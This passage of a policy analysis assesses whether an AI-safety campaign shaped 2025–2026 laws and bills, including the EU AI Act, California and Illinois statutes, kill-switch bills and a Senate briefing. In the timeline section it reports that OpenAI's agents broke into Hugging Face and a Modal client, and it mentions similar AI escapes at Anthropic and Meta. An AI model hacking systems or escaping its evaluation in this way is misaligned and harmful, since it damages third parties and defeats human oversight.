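The September letter is better evidence of what both wings would accept in a bill than the Declaration is, because its signatories asked senators for particular provisions rather than endorsing only the "spirit" of a text. Its three demands are the smallest set that organisations from both wings have endorsed in writing as the basis of a law: binding government standards, mandatory independent testing before deployment, and no override of stronger state laws.

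Only the testing demand appears, in some form, in both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Institute's own proposal. The executive branch has also moved toward it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, had given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This administration or a later one could drop that requirement without asking Congress, which is why Hawley wants a law.

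The Institute for Family Studies is the only plainly conservative organisation among the letter's 20 signatories, and it has received money from the Future of Life Institute. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist, runs another signatory, the Alliance for Secure AI. The Heritage Foundation, Humans First and the evangelical groups did not sign, and neither did any union. In their own earlier letter, the unions had asked for a federal floor but had not committed themselves to tests for loss of control.

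Still, the letter shows some movement towards the founders' view. Its signatories told the Senate that the most advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity". They included Consumer Reports, which is best known for testing consumer products, and a group that studies marriage.

An off-switch is the most likely addition to the set. The Declaration includes one, and a bipartisan bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require one in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Chaudhry endorsed the bill for the Institute in a July 2026 press release from Lieu's office, calling the technical means and legal authority to deactivate dangerous systems a "national security necessity". The allies are much further from agreeing on a law to prohibit superintelligence. Many conservatives have signed statements in favour of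 a prohibition, but the bill by Sanders and Greg Casar had no Republican sponsor at its launch.

Of the three demands, the one about state powers may lose the most support in Congress. Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act for the Republicans when it overrode state laws, but he has not put his name to the version that preserves stronger ones. Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act would also preserve stronger state laws, and it does have a Republican supporter, Maloy of Utah. Sacks had tried to stop a child safety bill in her state. She is the only Republican on any of the three December proposals, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft.

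## Whether the campaign changed what lawmakers take up

In 2026 Congress paid far more attention to the danger of losing control of AI than it had when the Institute began looking for allies, and Max Tegmark thinks the campaign's pressure is working. But an organisation that has demanded the same thing for years will seem influential when lawmakers take it up, even if something else prompted them. That year lawmakers also had runaway AI agents, a researcher's public resignation and warnings from AI companies to consider.

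### Agenda, wording and law

A campaign can bring a subject to lawmakers' attention, change the wording of a bill, or get a law passed, and success at one often doesn't lead to the next. In December 2023 experts briefed senators on "doomsday scenarios" for AI at one of Chuck Schumer's closed forums. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the forums, said afterwards that the group was considering "five or six" bills, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Extinction was therefore among the problems lawmakers were actively considering, but it did not remain so. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Congress paid little attention to AI after those sessions, until news of a system considered too dangerous for the public.

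The American political scientist John Kingdon explained why subjects come and go like this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately:

- **Problems.** A disaster, a crisis or a worrying statistic persuades lawmakers that something is wrong.
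- **Proposals.** Specialists work on solutions for years, often before anybody in power wants one.
- **Politics.** Elections, the public mood and changes of leadership make lawmakers more or less willing to act.

Lawmakers are most likely to act when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it tends to close quickly. A "policy entrepreneur" keeps a proposal ready and attaches it to whatever problem is getting attention.

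Credit is hard to assign. A disaster may get a bill a hearing, but only because somebody had already written the bill. Kingdon thought tracing an idea to its origin was mostly futile, since everyone he asked had got it from someone else.

The best evidence linking a change to one organisation is a dated draft whose wording later appears in the official text. Testimony that a bill's sponsor relies on is nearly as good, and so is a legislator's own account of why they acted. In the table, "documented" means there is evidence of this kind. "Plausible" means the Institute or a group it funds had pressed for the change beforehand and could have influenced the result, but so could others. "Unsupported" means there is no clear public evidence of anything beyond shared aims. Lobbyists do much of their work in private, so an unsupported link may still be real.

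| Case | Institute's part in getting the subject taken up | Institute's part in the wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act | Plausible | Plausible | In force since 2024 |
| California's SB 1047 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Plausible, through a group it funds | Unsupported | Signed in 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Signed in 2026 |
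| Sanders's Senate briefing | Documented for the event, plausible for its effect | Unsupported | No law |
| British superintelligence bills | Unsupported | Unsupported | Proposed by September 2026 |

### The European AI Act

The Institute's best claim to have changed a law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated AI systems according to their intended use, such as sorting job applications. A model like GPT-3 has no single intended use, so the proposal largely left it out. The Institute pointed out this gap in its public response that August. In November the Slovenian government, which was chairing the talks between member states, circulated a revised text with an article on general-purpose AI.

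ChatGPT can't have prompted that article, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. But the article wasn't what the Institute wanted. Under the Slovenian text, developers of general-purpose systems would have escaped most of the Act unless they marketed a system for a use the Act covered. The French government proposed real duties for these developers in 2022, and the member states agreed on a version of those duties in December, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added tougher rules in June 2023, and by then ChatGPT was probably a much bigger influence than any lobbyist.

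In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties on developers of general-purpose models with self-regulation, and the Institute campaigned against the proposal. Under the final agreement that December, all of these developers have some duties, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anthony Aguirre later chose the same number as his threshold for reporting.

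The Institute had asked early, kept staff in Brussels throughout, and got roughly what it asked for. Google and Microsoft were lobbying on the other side, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory documented in 2023, so someone had to argue against them. But academics and other charities were doing so too, and no known official draft uses the Institute's own words. It is therefore plausible that the Institute influenced lawmakers, and the link is stronger than any it has in America. This is not evidence that uniting left and right works, because the Institute did this work as a group of experts, before it had a coalition.

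### California and Illinois

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's official sponsors, meaning the outside groups that helped develop and promote it, were Encode Justice and the political arms of the Center for AI Safety and the Economic Security Project. The Institute was one of many public supporters.

Anthropic had a much clearer effect on the bill's text. In July 2024 the company wrote to legislators asking for specific changes. The next month Wiener, the bill's sponsor, removed a proposed state agency and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and he publicly said he had accepted some of Anthropic's suggestions. The Institute has no comparable record of a dated request, a matching amendment and an explanation from the sponsor.

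Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and he asked a group of academics to advise him on a better approach. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

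The wording of SB 53 owes most to a panel that existed because SB 1047 had failed, so everyone who helped get SB 1047 to the governor's desk can claim a small share of the credit. Encode, which the Institute has helped to fund, also co-sponsored SB 53. But funding Encode does not give the Institute control over it, and Encode's staff had campaigned on AI in California for years, so it would be wrong to count all of their work as the Institute's.

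California has since gone further. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in 2026. One directs a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes SB 1047's off-switch requirement, which is also one of the Institute's main demands.

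Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Illinois legislature normally finishes its regular session by the end of May, so it had probably passed the bill before the AI incidents of that July. The Institute supports independent audits, but so do Encode, the Center for AI Safety and, in some form, Anthropic. Without a draft, testimony or a sponsor's account showing the Institute's influence, there is no reason to credit it in particular.

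### The Senate briefing of 16 September

Tegmark's work with Bernie Sanders is much better documented. On 25 February 2026, Sanders told the Senate that the world was at the beginning of its "most profound technological revolution" (Congressional Record, 2026). On 29 April, he hosted a panel of American and Chinese scientists, including Tegmark, at the Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* reports that Sanders complained of "no serious discussion" of extinction in the Senate and cited the AI company heads' one-sentence statement of 2023. Tegmark said the chance of extinction was higher than Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent.

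That spring, Sanders also complained that Congress had done nothing since 1,000 experts, including Elon Musk, signed a warning letter in 2023, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). The letter, almost certainly the Institute's pause letter, had not brought about a pause, but three years later a senator was still using it to criticize his colleagues. The audience in April, though, consisted largely of congressional staff and progressive activists rather than senators, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

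In September Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private hour-long session. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The Institute had also kept the large companies out of New Orleans, but Sanders could have distrusted them without its influence.

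It is unclear which senators attended the briefing. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report (Fourlis, 2026), Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year" to set limits. Tegmark said concern was finally breaking through. Both men had just given the briefing, so their remarks are poor evidence of what the audience thought. A statement from a senator naming the briefing as a reason for supporting a bill would be much better evidence.

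That evening, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to maintain an off-switch. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day without hearing from the people in it.

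Kennedy had deliberately chosen a mild version. Companies, not the government, would control the switch, and he thought it was the only AI bill with a chance before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The Institute had also been advertising in Paul's state since February. Paul was the sort of Republican the coalition hoped to make nervous, but the advertisements probably gave him little to fear because he doesn't face voters again until 2028.

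### ControlAI and the British bills

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence were under way in both Britain and America by 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, led much of the British lobbying. Its staff briefed members of both houses of Parliament individually and asked them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. More than 100 members had backed such rules by December 2025.

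The Institute is connected to ControlAI mainly through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom The Guardian named as one of ControlAI's backers. Tallinn supports many AI safety groups, so his money is evidence of his own influence more than of the Institute's. The Institute's superintelligence statement may also have helped ControlAI by making the idea of a prohibition better known, though ControlAI was campaigning against superintelligence before the statement came out.

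Britain is a useful comparison because politicians there proposed a bill to ban superintelligence without an alliance like the one in New Orleans. Patient work by one specialist group seems to have been enough to prompt it. Passing the bill will be much harder, since few bills get through Parliament without the government's support.

### Which came first in 2026

The timeline covers the main events that might explain the attention in Congress. It starts before the coalition formed because some lawmakers had already taken up loss of control over AI.

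| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to test for loss of control | Lawmakers |
| 22 October 2025 | The Institute publishes the superintelligence statement | Campaign |
| 4 March 2026 | The Institute and its allies release the Declaration | Campaign |
| 29 April | Sanders hosts a panel with Tegmark | Lawmakers and campaign |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary federal review of new models | White House |
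| June | Anthropic urges developers to consider a pause | Company warning |
| July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow down | Company warning |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | Incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its agents were responsible; Senator Mark Warner introduces a testing bill | Incident, then lawmakers |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Lawmakers |
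| 10 August | Sanders asks three companies to pause | Lawmakers |
| 3 September | Sanders announces his ban on superintelligence | Lawmakers |
| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic and warns of extinction | Whistleblower |
| 10 September | News breaks of a bipartisan Senate bill | Lawmakers |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | Company warning |
| 15 September | The Institute holds the Pro-Human Assembly | Campaign |
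| 16 September | Sanders's Senate briefing; Paul blocks Kennedy's bill | Lawmakers and campaign |
| 29 September | The Senate talks have stalled | Lawmakers |

The campaign built on interest in AI safety that lawmakers already had. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that by 9 October 2025, about two weeks before the superintelligence statement, members of both parties had proposed a number of bills to regulate AI or offset job losses. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced one of them, which they wrote when the Institute had only just started building its coalition. In September 2026 they were still pressing their leaders for a vote on it, Solender reported.

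The Hugging Face break-in is the event most likely to have changed the mood in Congress. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation that led to it, and that an agent had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal. Hawley sent OpenAI's Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack for a planned Senate investigation. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, thought the hacks made his bill more urgent, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

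But Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI's admission, and legislators rarely write a bill that quickly. They had probably been working on it already, so the break-in can explain its timing better than its contents. The Institute endorsed the bill and had asked the White House for a compulsory off-switch sixteen months earlier. But SB 1047 had included an off-switch before that request, and the idea is much older than either. The Institute plausibly influenced the bill's wording, but this evidence doesn't show that it did.

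According to LaCasse, people with knowledge of the Senate negotiations told the news site Semafor that the whistleblower Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bipartisan bill. Landymore (2026), in *Aging Congress Is Completely Ill-Equipped to Regulate AI*, also thought the resignation had spurred concern in Congress. It had support from respected researchers, including Paul Christiano. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but now saw a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

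Within days of Coxon's post, senators were negotiating a bill that built on one John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, aides told Roll Call. Coxon therefore can't have inspired its contents. This fits Kingdon's account well, since the proposal had been available for two years and a new alarm gave its sponsors a reason to bring it back.

The Office of Rep. Whitesides wrote that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July statement by AI company employees, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. The bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. This is one of the few bills whose sponsors have named a specific document as its cause. Encode helped to organise the statement, so the Institute's money may have contributed to the bill, although the employees' names gave the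 statement most of its force.

The chief executives' calls for a slowdown came too late to explain the summer's bills. Those calls and OpenAI's lobbying may have helped keep lawmakers' attention on the subject in September. On 9 September the company emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

**Faster progress in AI** contributed to several of the other causes. For example, agents could break into Hugging Face only because they had become good at hacking. Axios reported that Sanders announced his ban on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Sanders (2026) began his August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg with news that someone had used AI to create new viruses, then turned to the break-in and similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta. He did not mention the Institute, but he quoted Yoshua Bengio, the employees' statement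 and the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons".

The Center for AI Safety, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI were also lobbying for limits on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for an international halt in their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement. The Institute is often one of many supporters on a list. The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) listed it among the endorsers of a July bill on security threats, together with Google and many other groups. Being on that list doesn't show that the Institute or Google prompted the bill.

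Legislators explain their interest in the issue mainly by citing incidents and people inside the companies. This is evidence against a large role for the Institute, but it is weaker than it looks, because a senator gains more by citing a hack or an engineer's misgivings than by admitting that a lobby group persuaded him. Voters may have mattered too. Bill Foster, a House Democrat who wants a select committee on AI, told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues his constituents raised with him. The Institute's strategy is meant to produce this kind of pressure from voters, but concern about data centres and job losses could easily account for it.

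Congress would probably have taken up runaway agents in the summer of 2026 even without the Institute's coalition. The Institute more likely helped by having experts and demands ready when Sanders wanted them. He had already appeared with Tegmark in April, and his ban on superintelligence came ten months after the Institute's statement made that demand famous. The Institute may also have influenced the SAFE AI Act, which, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let officials limit how quickly a company's systems improve. The Institute had asked in 2025 for a halt to self-improving AI. In both cases, other groups had made similar demands. The Institute could settle some of these questions by publishing dated copies of the comments and draft wording it has sent to legislators.

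### Demands without a result

The Institute has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2015, and for a moratorium and federal licences for advanced AI since 2023, without success. As of 5 December 2026, no binding federal law covered frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by a law firm, included only one enacted law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It overlaps with the campaign against deepfakes that the Institute started in 2024. However, Ted Cruz, its lead sponsor, credited Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, and the law puts no duties on the companies that build AI models.

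Many members of Congress still knew little about the subject. "There is a percentage of my colleagues who are still trying to spell AI," the House Democrat Sam Liccardo told Politico, as quoted by Landymore. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, Roll Call reported, though the Institute was holding its Assembly in the same city that day. When the Senate talks stalled two weeks later, Cruz told Everett and Gold he was "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

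The executive branch set up a review of new models, but companies had far more say in it than campaigners. Under Trump's June order, the government could examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release if the developer agreed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft of the rules in July and sent edits, according to Fortune (2026). More than two dozen advocates of AI safety, from the left and the right, had to write to the administration to ask what the rules were.
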